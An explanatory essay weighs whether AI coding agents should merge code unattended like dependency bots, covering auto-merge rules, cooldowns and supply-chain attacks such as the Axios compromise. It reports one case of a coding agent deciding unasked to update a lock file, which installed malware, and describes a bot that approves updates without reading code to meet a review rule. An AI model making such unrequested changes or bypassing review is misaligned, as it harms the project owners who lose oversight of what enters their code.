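# Should AI coding agents be allowed to merge code without a human, as dependency bots are?

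## How a change gets into a software project

A dependency bot, such as Dependabot or Renovate, tracks the outside packages a software project uses and proposes newer versions of them. Many projects let the bot merge its own proposals when set conditions are met, so a new version can enter the project's main code without a person deciding on it. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and proposes code changes of any kind with little or no step-by-step direction. Whether coding agents should get the same permission depends on what a human decision to merge contributes and whether anything else can supply it.

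### From a proposal to someone's computer

A project keeps its code in a repository, which holds the files and a history of every change to them. Developers treat one line of that history, the main branch, as the current version. Many repositories are on GitHub, a hosting site owned by Microsoft, and GitHub's terms are now in common use.

A stranger who finds a bug has no permission to change the project's repository, but can usually copy it to their own account, which is called a fork, and fix the bug there. They then open a pull request, which asks the project to accept the fix. This arrangement is popular in open source, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*, because newcomers can start work without coordinating with the project first. Each pull request has its own web page with a description, a discussion and a diff, which is a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text.

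Programs then check the proposed code automatically. Some build it to see whether it compiles. Others scan it for common mistakes or run tests, which feed the code known inputs and compare the output with what the developers expect. Developers call these automated checks continuous integration, or CI. Green ticks don't always mean that the code passed every check, because a skipped job is reported as a success and does not block the merge, according to GitHub's *Status checks*.

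Next, a person reviews the diff and comments on it, approves it or asks for revisions. Once the change meets the project's conditions, somebody presses a button to merge it, which makes it part of the main branch.

Most users don't get a merged change until it is released. To make a release, a maintainer (a person with authority to accept changes or publish releases) picks a state of the main branch, gives it a version number and publishes it. A JavaScript library usually goes to npm, a package registry, which is a public store from which other developers' tools download packages automatically. A package that a project relies on is called a dependency. Dependencies have their own dependencies, so a person who installs one application may be running code from hundreds of projects they have never heard of.

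Publishers who follow npm's advice use a package's three-digit version number to show what kind of change a release makes. They raise the last digit for a patch release, which contains only bug fixes that leave existing uses working, the middle digit for new features that break nothing, and the first digit when something will break. The registry does not test whether a patch release contains only bug fixes. But when a developer adds a package to a project, the default rule, according to npm, is to accept later fixes and non-breaking features automatically. Unless the project has locked its dependencies to exact versions, the next installation can bring in a new release without anyone on the project having to approve it.

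### The ladder of roles

People usually gain access to a project in stages. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles. "Read" suits people who look and discuss. "Triage" also lets them label, close and assign bug reports and pull requests, but not change the code. "Write" is the big step, because it lets someone change the code. "Maintain" adds some project settings, and "admin" adds the rest, including the power to change the rules. Triage and maintain were added later. Before then, according to GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019), an organisation that wanted to give a volunteer more than read access had to let them modify source code.

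Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser, has a ladder of this kind. Its triagers hold GitHub's triage role, and the collaborators above them review and merge changes. Node.js has required two collaborators to approve a pull request, or one if it has been open for more than seven days. Existing collaborators nominate new ones, and the project looks for people who have made significant contributions. Other projects divide the work differently. According to *Roles and responsibilities* from Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines, a change to the project's documentation needs one sign-off from a reviewer, who vouches for technical accuracy, and another from an approver.

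Projects enforce such rules with settings. An administrator can make the main branch a protected branch, and GitHub then blocks any merge that lacks the required approvals or fails the required checks. A project can have an approval lapse when new code is added, or require that someone other than the last person to add code approve the result. It can also name code owners in a file that assigns parts of the repository to people, and require an owner's approval for any change to their part. Approval from one owner is enough, even if the file lists several for that part. GitHub's *About code owners* advises projects to give the file itself an owner.

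By default, GitHub doesn't apply branch protection restrictions to administrators, according to its *About protected branches* page. A project can therefore appear to require two people to agree on every change while an administrator can still merge alone.

### Five permissions

Someone who asks whether an agent should have "access" to a project could mean any of five things.

| Permission | Who usually holds it on GitHub | What it exposes |
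|---|---|---|
| To propose a change | Anyone who can read the repository | Reviewers' time |
| To have checks run on it | Known contributors; newcomers may have to wait for a maintainer | The project's computers, and any passwords or keys the checks can reach |
| To approve it | The write role and above, but never the author | The judgement that the change is good |
| To merge it | The write role and above, within the branch's rules | The main code |
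| To publish a release | The write role and above; npm keeps its own list of publishers | The machines of everyone who installs the package |

Proposing a change takes almost no effort, which has become a problem. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests across GitHub in January 2023. By mid-2026 the monthly figure had passed 90 million, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, while a human reviewer still needed about as long to read each one. Since February 2026 GitHub (2026) has let projects turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators. A later setting limits how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, including any that an AI agent opened for them.

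A check can run the proposer's code on computers that the project is responsible for. In 2021, people were abusing pull requests to mine cryptocurrency this way. GitHub (2021) responded by requiring someone with write access to approve the checks on a first-time contributor's pull request before they run. A similar restriction applies by default to the company's own coding agent, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains.

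Anyone with read access to a project can review a pull request and mark it "approve", but only approvals from accounts with write access count toward the project's required approvals. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. Administrators can now let an approval from GitHub's AI reviewer count, so the approver need not be a person, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

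Merging is often automatic already. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* explains that someone with write access can enable auto-merge on a pull request, and GitHub then merges it once the required reviews and checks are complete. If a person approved the change, a person still decided to accept it, even though nobody pressed the merge button. In a small project with no required approvals, the maintainer makes that decision by reading the diff, then merges the change without a separate approval step.

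"Merging without a human" therefore concerns the third and fourth permissions together, since no person approves or merges the particular change. At most, people chose the rule that let it through, perhaps years before the change was written.

The fifth permission matters because it largely settles who gets hurt. If a bad change reaches the main branch and no release follows, the damage mostly stays inside the project, and the developers can undo the merge. A published version lands on the machines of people who have never seen the repository, and undoing the merge does not take it off them. (For a website that updates itself from the main branch after every merge, the fourth and fifth permissions are in practice the same one.)

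Projects do not always keep merging and publishing separate. GitHub's write role lets an account approve and merge changes, create releases and publish packages to GitHub's own registry, so an account given the role to merge small fixes can do the rest as well. npm keeps a separate list of who may publish, but it also lets a project give that right to an automated workflow. In an example from npm's instructions, once someone attaches a version tag to the code, the workflow tests, builds and publishes the package without further human action.

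A project can again require a person's approval at this point. In May 2026 GitHub opened a queue in which a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of the password (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). Since September, workflows that a project newly authorises can put versions in the queue by default but need an extra permission to publish directly. The approval button also stays disabled until a malware scan has finished (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026).

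Letting machines merge code and having a human approve each release is probably a much weaker safeguard than having a human approve each merge. A release may contain dozens of merged changes, and approving it proves only that the maintainer was present, since they can do so without reading the code. npm allows a maintainer to approve up to 100 package versions with one confirmation and one two-factor challenge.

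### Two changes to the same project

Imagine a small JavaScript library that reads calendar files and passes their events to other programs. It uses someone else's package to handle dates, locked to an exact version. One morning it has two new pull requests.

The first change comes from a dependency bot. It edits one line in the file that lists the library's dependencies, moving the date package from version 2.4.1 to 2.4.2. A reviewer can see at a glance that nothing else has changed, and the automated checks show whether the library still passes its tests with the new version. The diff doesn't show whether 2.4.2 is a harmless bug fix from the usual publisher, as its version number implies. The new code is in the date package, so a reviewer who wanted to be sure would have to fetch both published versions and compare them, and they might differ by five lines or five thousand. A maintainer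 who approves the update after looking at the one line has mostly decided to trust the date package's publishers, and probably made that decision when the library first adopted the package.

The second pull request comes from a coding agent. A user had reported that the library crashes on calendar files that break off in the middle of an event, as happens when a download fails. The agent has written a 60-line fix to the parser, the part of the library that turns the raw text of a file into structured data, and has added a test. Here the reviewer can see every line of the change, but also has much more to judge. They have to check whether the fix works for broken-off files in general or only for the one the user sent, whether files that used to load still load in the same way, and whether all of the new code serves the fix. They also have to consider security, because a parser handles files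 from strangers and a mistake in it can create a security hole. The added test passes, but the agent wrote both the test and the fix, so both could reflect the same misunderstanding of the problem.

One of the reviewer's questions is what the library should do when a file breaks off. It could reject the file, keep the complete events and drop the unfinished one, or guess at the missing part. The question has no technical answer because it depends on what the library is for, which somebody has to decide. Until they do, no test can show whether the agent chose correctly.

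The one-line update may bring in far more unread code than the 60-line fix, but a program can fully verify that the update changes only the last digit of a version number, on one line of one file. No comparable rule identifies correct parser fixes. The date package's new version is also public, so other projects install it too, and one of them may be first to find out if it is broken or malicious. The agent's 60 lines exist nowhere else, and nobody has run them outside the pull request's own checks.

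Which features of the update made it acceptable to merge without a human, and does the parser fix share them? If the update was acceptable because its form was fixed, an agent could be given the same permission for changes with an equally fixed form, but the parser fix would still need a person. If projects were relying on other users to run into problems first, newly written code would not qualify, however good its author, because no one else has used it yet. Or maintainers may have let the bots merge mainly because the updates were numerous and dull to review, in which case the bots are a weak precedent for merging any other change without a human.

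## How dependency bots came to merge their own updates

The early dependency bots only proposed updates. In 2017, Mirhosseini and Parnin found that JavaScript projects using one of these bots, Greenkeeper, updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without such a tool, but merged only 32% of its pull requests. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) recounts the explanation that developers whose code had broken after one automated update distrusted the next, and those who received too many began to ignore them all.

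Renovate appeared in January 2017, and developers merged the first Dependabot pull request that April, according to GitHub's *One million Dependabot pull requests merged*. The Dependabot team joined GitHub in 2019 and built a new version into the site. Greenkeeper shut down in 2020. The older Dependabot, by then called Dependabot Preview, ran until August 2021 and had an auto-merge feature that the new version lacked.

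In *Goodbye Dependabot Preview, hello Dependabot!*, its 2021 notice of the switch, GitHub said it left auto-merge out because "we always recommend verifying your dependencies before merging them". The notice doesn't mention attacks, but He et al. report that GitHub had a more specific worry, that auto-merge would let malicious packages spread without maintainers supervising them.

In the same notice, though, GitHub suggested that people who had vetted their dependencies, or who used only internal ones, install another company's auto-merge app or write a workflow, a script that GitHub runs when something happens in a repository. Third-party arrangements of this kind merged 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests in the projects that He and colleagues studied. Renovate has its own auto-merge feature, but a project has to switch it on.

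In January 2026 GitHub removed several commands that maintainers could give Dependabot by commenting on a pull request, including the command to merge. GitHub (2025) said the change would reduce confusion, improve reliability and encourage use of the site's ordinary tools, and GitHub (2026) repeated these reasons when it removed the commands. The change was therefore probably not a further restriction on merging. A person had to type the merge command, and rules that merge without a person can still use GitHub's general auto-merge function.

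GitHub declined to build automatic merging into its own dependency bot, but individual projects wrote rules that allowed it anyway. Dependency bots therefore didn't earn the right to merge as Node.js volunteers do, by contributing good work until existing collaborators nominate them.

### What a rule checks

JHipster, an open-source tool that generates the starting code for web applications, has a fairly typical rule. *Supply chain attacks every other morning*, from the security company GitGuardian, reproduces the rule's main lines. GitGuardian found thousands of similar rules with a simple search of GitHub.

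The workflow first confirms that it is running in JHipster's own repository and that Dependabot's account opened the pull request. The same edit from a person would not pass this check. Attackers have forged Dependabot's name on commits, so it is safer to check which account opened the pull request. The workflow then looks up the type of version change. It leaves major updates for a person to handle. For anything smaller, it turns on auto-merge, and GitHub merges the pull request once the project's required checks have passed.

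No step involves reading the new version of the package. The tests may run some of its code, but only the parts the project uses and only in situations somebody thought to test. The rule also doesn't depend on Dependabot's past performance.

Whether a bot may merge an update depends largely on the type of version change, and so on semantic versioning, the convention behind three-part version numbers. A patch number is only the publisher's promise that existing uses will keep working, and even a careful publisher can break it. Suppose version 2.4.1 of the date package in the earlier example put midnight events on the wrong day, and the calendar library contained a line of code that corrected this. Once a patch fixes the bug, the library's correction will put those events on the wrong day again. The date package's publishers had no way of knowing that the line existed.

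Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, cite two studies, from 2017 and 2022, that found breaking changes in minor and patch releases of Java packages. Evidence from other projects could in principle show whether a particular release breaks existing code. For this purpose, Dependabot displays a compatibility score, which is the percentage of test runs that passed when projects made the same update. When He and colleagues collected the scores, only 3.4% of pull requests had one. Even among 20 heavily used npm packages, 98.5% of the 1,629 possible updates they sampled had no score.

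A publisher who means harm can also call the release a patch.

Projects mostly set the same limit as JHipster. In *How to review Dependabot pull requests*, the Ministry of Justice tells British civil servants to review major versions in detail. Cancer Research UK describes a workflow that merges only minor and patch updates that pass the required checks, and warns its teams that these could still break an application. The sample rule in *Dependabot with auto-merge*, from the Norwegian public-sector software platform Nais, holds back major versions of ordinary packages but merges every new version of a GitHub Action, a ready-made component that projects use to build their automated checks. That exception is lenient, since a bad version of an Action runs inside the system that is supposed to do the checking.

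### GOV.UK and Cambridge

GOV.UK, the British government's website, consists of many applications in separate repositories. Its developers built a service that approves and merges certain Dependabot pull requests once a day. According to *govuk-dependabot-merger*, the service's user guide, a team opts in by adding a settings file to its repository and then adding the repository to a central list.

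In the settings file, a team chooses which types of version change may merge, and it can vary this for each package. The guide's example allows patch and minor updates in general but only patch updates for Rails, a large web framework, and excludes one package. By default the service doesn't merge updates to external dependencies, which are packages that GOV.UK doesn't maintain, but a team can include all of them or only the ones it names. The service won't merge a pull request whose tests are failing, and it doesn't run on weekends or bank holidays.

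The original rule was stricter and excluded any pull request that also changed a package missing from the team's list. Updating one package usually changes several that it depends on, so the service merged only one pull request in its first three months, according to *Ignore subdependencies* (2023). The developers dropped the condition because it let almost nothing through, and one merge can hardly have shown that the bot was reliable. Experience with the bot may have mattered more later, when GOV.UK began to let teams include external packages.

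The service needs a digital key that can approve and merge pull requests in other GOV.UK repositories. *Limited team access to avoid privilege escalation* (2023) records that the developers limited access to the service because they worried that a colleague who could edit it might use its key to merge their own code into live applications. A key can permit much more than the auto-merge rule that relies on it. The developers wrote the GOV.UK service to merge only version updates, but its key would work for any other change.

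The University of Cambridge's central IT developers use Renovate on GitLab, a rival to GitHub that calls pull requests "merge requests". The University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot* describes three settings:

| Level | What merges without a person |
|---|---|
| Gentle | Patch updates, refreshes of the lock file (the record of exact versions in use), and "digest pinning", which ties a dependency to a fingerprint of its exact contents |
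| Moderate | All of the above, and minor updates |
| Disabled | Nothing |

Since 10 August 2026, projects on the shared configuration have had the moderate level by default. Cambridge teams now have to opt out of auto-merge, whereas GOV.UK teams have to opt in. According to the guide, teams should choose a level based on how much confidence they have in their automated checks, not on the list of update types, because the list may change. The guide's example of a team with good reason to disable auto-merge is one that installs the application by hand, has very few tests and has no trial copy to try changes on first.

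Cambridge's projects also require an approval from someone other than the author of a merge request, and Renovate can't approve its own. The developers got round this with a second bot. According to the University of Cambridge's *Auto-merging renovatebot Merge Requests*, this bot approves a merge request if Renovate both opened it and set it to merge automatically. The approval lapses if someone then adds further changes. The guide calls the bot "a basic reviewer", though it doesn't look at the code. Its approval meets the requirement for a second party, so these updates can merge without a human approving them.

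The second bot approves updates only during the working day, Monday to Friday, so that someone is more likely to be around to undo a bad one. The developers expect some bad updates to get through, so they rely on quick repair as well as prevention. Quick repair is sensible when the likely failure is a broken web page, but it does much less against malware, which may have copied passwords before anyone reverts the change.

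### How people handle the pull requests

In the largest study here, He and colleagues examined 502,752 Dependabot pull requests, excluding security fixes, from 1,823 projects up to February 2022. Developers merged 70% of them, far above Greenkeeper's 32%, and half of those merges happened within about four hours. But the researchers included only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests, which leaves out projects that tried the bot and ignored it.

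They also measured how far 613 JavaScript projects lagged behind the latest versions of their dependencies. The average lag fell from 49 days to 25 in the three months after a project adopted Dependabot. It had also fallen in the three months before, from 74 days, so some of the later improvement probably came from teams that were already updating their dependencies.

Of the 131 developers surveyed, about 85% agreed that they respond quickly to a Dependabot pull request if they can merge it safely. Many seem to have judged safety by the test results. One wrote that they almost never had to look at the pull requests, because they had tests and 99.99% merged automatically. Others used the bot only as a reminder and did the updates themselves.

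The median project had received 204 Dependabot pull requests. About 31% of respondents said the bot often opened more than they could handle, though 47% disagreed. By the time of the study, 206 of the projects had dropped Dependabot. Of the 27 that recorded why, nine blamed excessive notifications and three blamed the lack of auto-merge. Most of the 206 kept automating their updates, 122 of them with Renovate.

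From July 2025 to April 2026, Tanaka and colleagues followed 1,462 of GitHub's most popular repositories that use Dependabot. The bot opened 95,516 pull requests in that time, and about one repository in seven used GitHub's own auto-merge on at least one of them. The true share is higher because the researchers couldn't detect merges by outside apps, but most well-known open-source projects probably still don't use auto-merge.

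GOV.UK's current manual, *Manage dependencies with Dependabot*, describes how to review an update by hand. The reviewer reads the release notes, compares the old and new code, confirms that the published package links back to the same repository, and perhaps checks that a regular contributor made the release. But the manual also says that human review "may not offer significant security benefits" and recommends thorough tests and security scanning instead. It advises teams to use the automatic merger whenever they can.

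Together, the studies and policies suggest that projects automated these merges because there were so many and people learned very little from looking at the one-line diffs. Those are reasonable grounds for auto-merge, but they would not apply to a change like the parser fix.

### Whom the rule trusts

Axios is a JavaScript package for sending requests over the internet, and its main series has over 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026, an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account published two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. They stayed on npm for about three hours, according to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*.

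Dependabot made the first update that GitGuardian saw in a public repository, five minutes after the release. At JHipster, an update began 40 minutes after the release, and the project's rule merged it 16 minutes later. The rule had worked as intended, because Dependabot had opened the pull request, the version number was that of a small update, and the required checks did not stop it.

GitGuardian found at least 895 public repositories that had moved to a malicious version, 527 of which were still available to examine during its analysis. Bots had opened 154 pull requests in those 527 repositories, and projects merged 95 of them into their main code. Bots merged 50 of the 95 with no human involvement, and people presumably merged the other 45, approving the malware as a routine update. This doesn't show that people are as bad as automatic rules at stopping malware, because nobody knows how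 many maintainers saw the update and held off.

Anyone who merges an update automatically is trusting the package's publisher and assuming that the publisher still controls the account. Dependabot's own reliability matters little, because the bot doesn't write the code it proposes. Even if it had proposed ten million updates without a mistake, the next one could still deliver malware. Most updates are harmless because most publishers are honest and competent.

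This makes the bots a poor precedent for coding agents. Years of uneventful dependency updates are mainly evidence that the people who publish packages are reliable. A project that lets an agent merge a parser fix has no outside publisher to rely on, so it has to trust the agent and its own checks.

Agents can also change dependencies themselves, outside any rules a project has set for its bots. GitGuardian helped investigate a case where a coding agent working on a company's machine-learning experiment decided to update the project's lock file. The update brought in a compromised release of LiteLLM, a package for working with language models, and the malware ran. The company wasn't monitoring the project and found the infection only because the system was under unusual load.

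Scanning for known malware helps a little. GitHub switched off Dependabot's malware alerts in 2022 because they flagged companies' private packages that shared names with malicious public ones. It brought the alerts back for npm in March 2026, according to GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026). The alerts rely on a database of known cases, so they can't flag a malicious release until someone has identified it.

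### Waiting for someone else to find the problem

A cooldown makes the bot ignore a new release until it has been public for a set number of days, in the hope that anything badly wrong will have come to light by then. Renovate introduced the option in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, and projects that had updated at once could find that their software no longer built. Security became a reason for cooldowns later. In February 2023, *Dependency auto-merge policy* (2023), from the Office of the Public Guardian, a British government agency, proposed pairing auto-merge with a three-day wait in case a release turned out to be "mistaken, malicious or damaging".

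Dependabot gained the option to delay updates in July 2025. By the end of April 2026, only 135 of the 1,462 repositories that Tanaka and colleagues followed had used it, most commonly with a wait of seven days. The researchers could find a motive in 92 cases. Security was a motive in 83 of them, and in 43 of those the project was responding to a warning from an automated scanner. Projects with auto-merge have the most to gain from a delay, since they may have no other chance to catch a bad release. But after accounting for other differences between projects, the researchers found no clear evidence that auto-merge users were more likely to have set one.

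GitHub has since settled the matter for most of them by making a three-day wait the default, except for security updates. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, whose malicious versions were online for about two hours. It also cites a review of 21 well-known incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Cambridge adopted a three-day wait on 13 October 2026, two months after it made the moderate level standard, with an exemption for packages from its own systems. Some organisations vary the wait by risk. The Ministry of Justice recommends three days for patch versions, seven for minor and 14 for major, while GOV.UK's manual suggests three days for most packages and seven for infrastructure tools.

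GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against malicious code that stays dormant for weeks, a compromised build system, or sabotage by a package's own maintainer. A cooldown also depends on other people finding problems during the wait. GitHub is counting on researchers and scanners, who can examine a release before any ordinary project installs it. But the reassuring figures come from years in which many projects installed new versions immediately, and some problems surface only when a user notices something odd, as the company with the overloaded system did. If nearly everyone waits three days, some of those warnings will come three days later.

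Waiting is also risky when the new release fixes a security hole, because the old version stays in use after the fix is public and anyone can compare the two to see what changed. *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents, points out that update bots already leave projects on outdated versions for a while and that cooldowns lengthen the gap. AI probably makes the gap more dangerous. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack, so projects need to patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already advises organisations to apply updates as soon as possible and ideally automatically. GOV.UK's manual gives this advice as the reason for its merger.

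Dependabot avoids much of the conflict by proposing security updates immediately. But it identifies those updates from a public database of vulnerabilities. If a publisher fixes a hole without reporting it, or reports it a few days later, the release looks like any other patch and Dependabot holds it back. An attacker who studies the change can exploit the hole in the meantime. The choice of delay depends a good deal on how often this happens, and Tanaka and colleagues say their study doesn't establish either three days or seven as the best length.

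The University of Cambridge's *How to get started with renovatebot* leaves urgent updates to developers. A developer who needs a security fix early can tick a box on a page that Renovate maintains, and the bot will propose the update on its next run. Most minor and patch updates usually have no such box because Renovate groups them into a single merge request, so the developer has to make the update by hand.

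## Limits on what may merge unattended

The rules for dependency bots are scope limits that restrict which files, kinds of change or sizes of change may merge without a human deciding. Some of the most detailed belong to public package collections, which constantly receive similar pull requests, many from people the organisers have never met. A coding agent is in some ways more like those contributors than like Dependabot, which does only one job.

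### Rules about the form of a change

Julia is a programming language popular in scientific computing. Its General registry lists the packages that Julia's installer can find, along with where their code is stored, their versions and the other packages they need. To publish a package or a new version, an author uses a program called Registrator, which opens a pull request to the registry. Only pull requests opened by Registrator can merge automatically, according to Julia's description of the registry.

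JuliaRegistries' *Automatic merging guidelines* lists eleven checks for a new version of a package. The version number has to follow directly from an existing one, so a package at 1.1.0 can move to 1.1.1, 1.2.0 or 2.0.0 but can't skip to 1.3.0. The package must also install and load, have an open-source licence, and limit which versions of its dependencies it accepts.

A new package's name must also differ from every existing name by at least three edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one character or swaps two neighbouring ones. Another check scores how similar the new name looks to an existing one. When the original *Announcement* of automatic merging appeared on Julia's forum, a reader asked whether people could use automatic merging to add malicious packages with names very similar to existing ones. One of the organisers replied that this was part of the reason new packages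 wait three days, and agreed that the registry should also check the distance between names.

A new version of an existing package waits only 15 minutes before it can merge automatically. During that time, anyone can stop the automatic merge by commenting on the pull request, though comments tagged "noblock" don't stop it. Objectors don't need a special role or proof that something is wrong, because their comment only sends the pull request to a human.

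People use the three days to discuss proposed packages. *Reduce package registration waiting period*, a thread on the same forum, describes an author who proposed the name GRPF.jl, discussed it with commenters and registered the package as RootsAndPoles.jl instead. Updates wait only fifteen minutes, which is too short for that kind of discussion, so the registry relies almost entirely on its checks for them.

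JuliaRegistries calls the guidelines "deliberately conservative". A good package can fail them, in which case a person reviews it. This is sensible, because merging a harmful change can do far more damage than having a reviewer spend a few minutes on a harmless one. But none of the checks examines what the code does. Loading a package shows only that it starts, and a registered package's author can put anything in the next version.

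Conan Center, run by JFrog, is a public collection of C and C++ libraries. It stores a recipe for each library, a script that fetches and builds the source code. Under the October 2022 rules in Conan Center's *Labels*, a bot put the label "Bump dependencies" on any pull request that only raised the version numbers of libraries a recipe already used. Another label covered pull requests that only added a new version of the library itself, from the same web domain as earlier versions. Labelled pull requests merged immediately without anyone's approval if the automated checks passed and the contributor had signed the project's legal agreement. If a pull request changed anything else, the bot withheld the label because, according to the page, "we need to be very careful about false positives".

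JHipster's rule accepts only Dependabot's pull requests, but Conan Center's applied to any admitted contributor. Staff admitted newcomers by hand, about once a week, after looking at their GitHub activity. A coding agent using an admitted account could in principle have had its version bumps merged on the same terms as a human's. The checks built each library in more than 100 configurations but did not run its tests by default, so they mostly showed that the code compiled.

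The label rule may no longer apply. Conan Center's *Drop Conan 1.x from CCI documentation* (2024) removed the labels page from the index and ended manual approval of newcomers. Conan Center has since redesigned the service that runs its checks.

The volunteers at conda-forge, a package collection used heavily in scientific Python, let each package's maintainers choose what a bot may merge unattended. The bot opens pull requests in each package's repository, called a feedstock, for new versions and for "migrations", updates that many packages need when something they share changes. According to a 2025 version of conda-forge's documentation, maintainers can use one line in a settings file to let the bot merge all of its successful pull requests, only the new versions, or only the migrations. conda-forge's *Configuring your feedstock* still listed the bot's settings in July 2026. However, conda-forge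 doesn't allow feedstocks to have custom workflow files.

### Nixpkgs and the right to ask

In Nixpkgs, the package collection behind the Linux distribution NixOS, maintainers look after particular packages but, unlike maintainers in most projects, can't merge changes to them. A much smaller group of committers can merge anything. There are roughly 20 maintainers for every committer, according to Nixpkgs' *CI support files*, and the project built a merge bot to relieve the bottleneck.

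A maintainer asks for a merge in a comment addressed to the bot. The bot then checks that the pull request touches only packages in the `pkgs/by-name` directory and that the person asking maintains every one of them. A committer must also have opened or approved the pull request, unless it came from r-ryantm, an update bot similar to Dependabot, or the project's own automation created it to copy a change to an older release.

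A person therefore still decides on every change. The bot limits that person's authority to their own packages, which GitHub's write role can't do because it covers a whole repository. A project could limit a coding agent in the same way. The agent would have no write access and could only request a merge, and a separate program that the agent couldn't edit would decide whether the request was allowed. In Nixpkgs, most changes to the bot need approval from the team that runs the automated checks, but a change to what the bot may merge, or for whom, also needs the core team's agreement.

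Walther's *workflows/bot*, the change that let maintainers merge after a committer's approval, counts an approval only if it applies to the latest version of the pull request. According to a comment in the code, authors could otherwise add bad code between the approval and the merge. The bot's current list of conditions doesn't include passing tests, although an earlier list, in the project's *maintainers/README*, required it to wait for all build checks except those for macOS.

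The first proposal, made by Lassulus and Mic92 in *Announcing nixpkgs-merge-bot*, was looser and would let maintainers merge any pull request that touched only their own packages in the directory. The project had 3,030 maintainers, 203 committers and nearly 5,000 open pull requests. One maintainer replied that they had sometimes waited more than four weeks for a version change to their own package to be merged.

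Others were alarmed. One wrote that the obvious risk was people merging their own changes, followed by collusion and "useful-idiot scenarios", in which a well-meaning maintainer merges something for someone else. Maintainers previously couldn't merge, so the project had let people add themselves to the maintainer list without much scrutiny. The list now had thousands of people whom nobody had vetted for the new role, and anyone who wanted to merge a change to a package had a reason to join it. Package owners also had a reason to move their packages into the directory, where merges would be faster. A contributor who had been moving packages there for unrelated reasons said the bot made them reconsider, because each move would now reduce security.

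A defender of the bot answered that most committers would merge a change "without a second thought" once a maintainer had approved it, so the extra approval added little. A critic replied that even a quick glance can catch something odd, such as a new download location or a large unexplained patch. The critic also saw an advantage in offering narrow commit rights, since fewer people would then need full ones. Another supporter argued that the worries applied equally to the 200 existing committers, whose access the project might eventually remove.

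Commenters suggested many other limits, including a ban on merging one's own changes, a daily quota, a cap on how many packages a change could force the project to rebuild, and a 24-hour wait during which anyone could object. Someone proposed that the bot at first only report what it would have merged.

According to Thalheim's note in *CONTRIBUTING.md*, the bot at one stage merged only pull requests from r-ryantm. It later accepted changes from committers, and then changes that a committer had approved. These limits address the worry about self-merging fairly well, because neither a maintainer nor an accomplice can supply the change without a committer's involvement. Being able to merge updates may also make maintainers more attentive. A participant in the *Announcing nixpkgs-merge-bot* thread argued that it would give them more reason to check the updates.

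*Nixpkgs-merge-bot committer pull request merge strategy* describes a worry that arose when the bot began to accept committers' pull requests. Committers sometimes open a pull request before they are sure of it and leave it for a while so others can comment, and a maintainer who didn't know this custom might merge it too soon. Others suggested marking such changes as drafts. Automatic rules tend to expose unwritten customs like this one, and a coding agent would be even less likely than a newcomer to know them.

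Nixpkgs contributors had already discussed merging a bot's updates without human review. In *How many people are paid to work on Nix/Nixpkgs?*, one suggested automatically approving pull requests from the bot r-ryantm after a week because they were "the best tested PRs in existence". ryantm, who wrote the bot and looked at every one of its pull requests, disagreed and estimated that 5 to 15% were bad in some way. Some broke when people ran them, some broke other packages, and some needed to be merged together with related updates. ryantm thought automatic merging would be safe only if a package and everything that depended on it had tests.

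Another contributor objected that automatic merging would let upstream authors, who develop the original software, get code into nixpkgs just by publishing a new version. Anyone who took over an author's account could do the same. One person replied that free software authors were unlikely to abuse this, but conceded that someone could steal their credentials. Another reply was that this was already possible, since by one estimate 99% of the Haskell packages updated with little or no human involvement. A third participant doubted that reviewers could catch a carefully hidden weakness anyway. The critic agreed that other safeguards were weak but still wanted human review as an additional one, and preferred slightly older software that somebody had looked at.

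The estimate that 5 to 15% of the pull requests had something wrong with them is probably the most useful evidence in this debate. It is one person's impression, but that person had read all the pull requests, which had a narrow form and had passed more testing than most. If the estimate is right, a narrow form alone doesn't make a change good.

### Wikipedia's approval for each task

English Wikipedia has had a committee for approving bots, the Bot Approvals Group, since 2004. In 2014 bots made about 15% of the edits across all language editions, according to a figure cited in Dalgali and Crowston's *Factors Influencing Approval of Wikipedia Bots*.

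Under Wikipedia's bot policy as of May 2024, a person who wants to run a bot must describe precisely what it will do, and should be an editor in good standing with experience of that kind of task. A member of the group that approves bots usually allows a short trial, during which the operator reviews the edits and repairs any mistakes. Other editors can comment before the group decides. In one successful request that Dalgali and Crowston quote, the trial consisted of 52 edits. The operator made the first few by hand, previewed the rest and saw no errors. A trial that short can reveal only fairly common mistakes.

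A bot is approved only for a specific task. If it archives old discussions for one group of editors, its operator can change the age at which it archives them, but should apply again before archiving another group's page. The operator is responsible for everything the bot does, including repairs. Bots normally make no more than 20 edits a minute, and all but the most urgent tasks should run slowly enough for people to review the edits. Many bots have a stop button on their user page. Administrators can block a bot that exceeds its approval, and the group that grants approval can withdraw it after a complaint.

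People may dislike what a bot does even after a successful trial. HagermanBot, which added signatures to comments that editors had forgotten to sign, was approved and then made mistakes identifying unsigned comments. After its operator fixed the faults, some editors were angry that it worked as designed, because it signed their comments before they could do so themselves.

The policy also bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, including seemingly safe ones such as correcting spelling, grammar and punctuation. An apparent misspelling can be a name or part of a quotation, and no list of exceptions would cover every case. A bot may make such changes if its operator can show in advance that it will make no mistakes, for instance by supplying a complete list of the changes. The community can also decide to accept a certain rate of mistakes, as it has for bots that revert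 vandalism.

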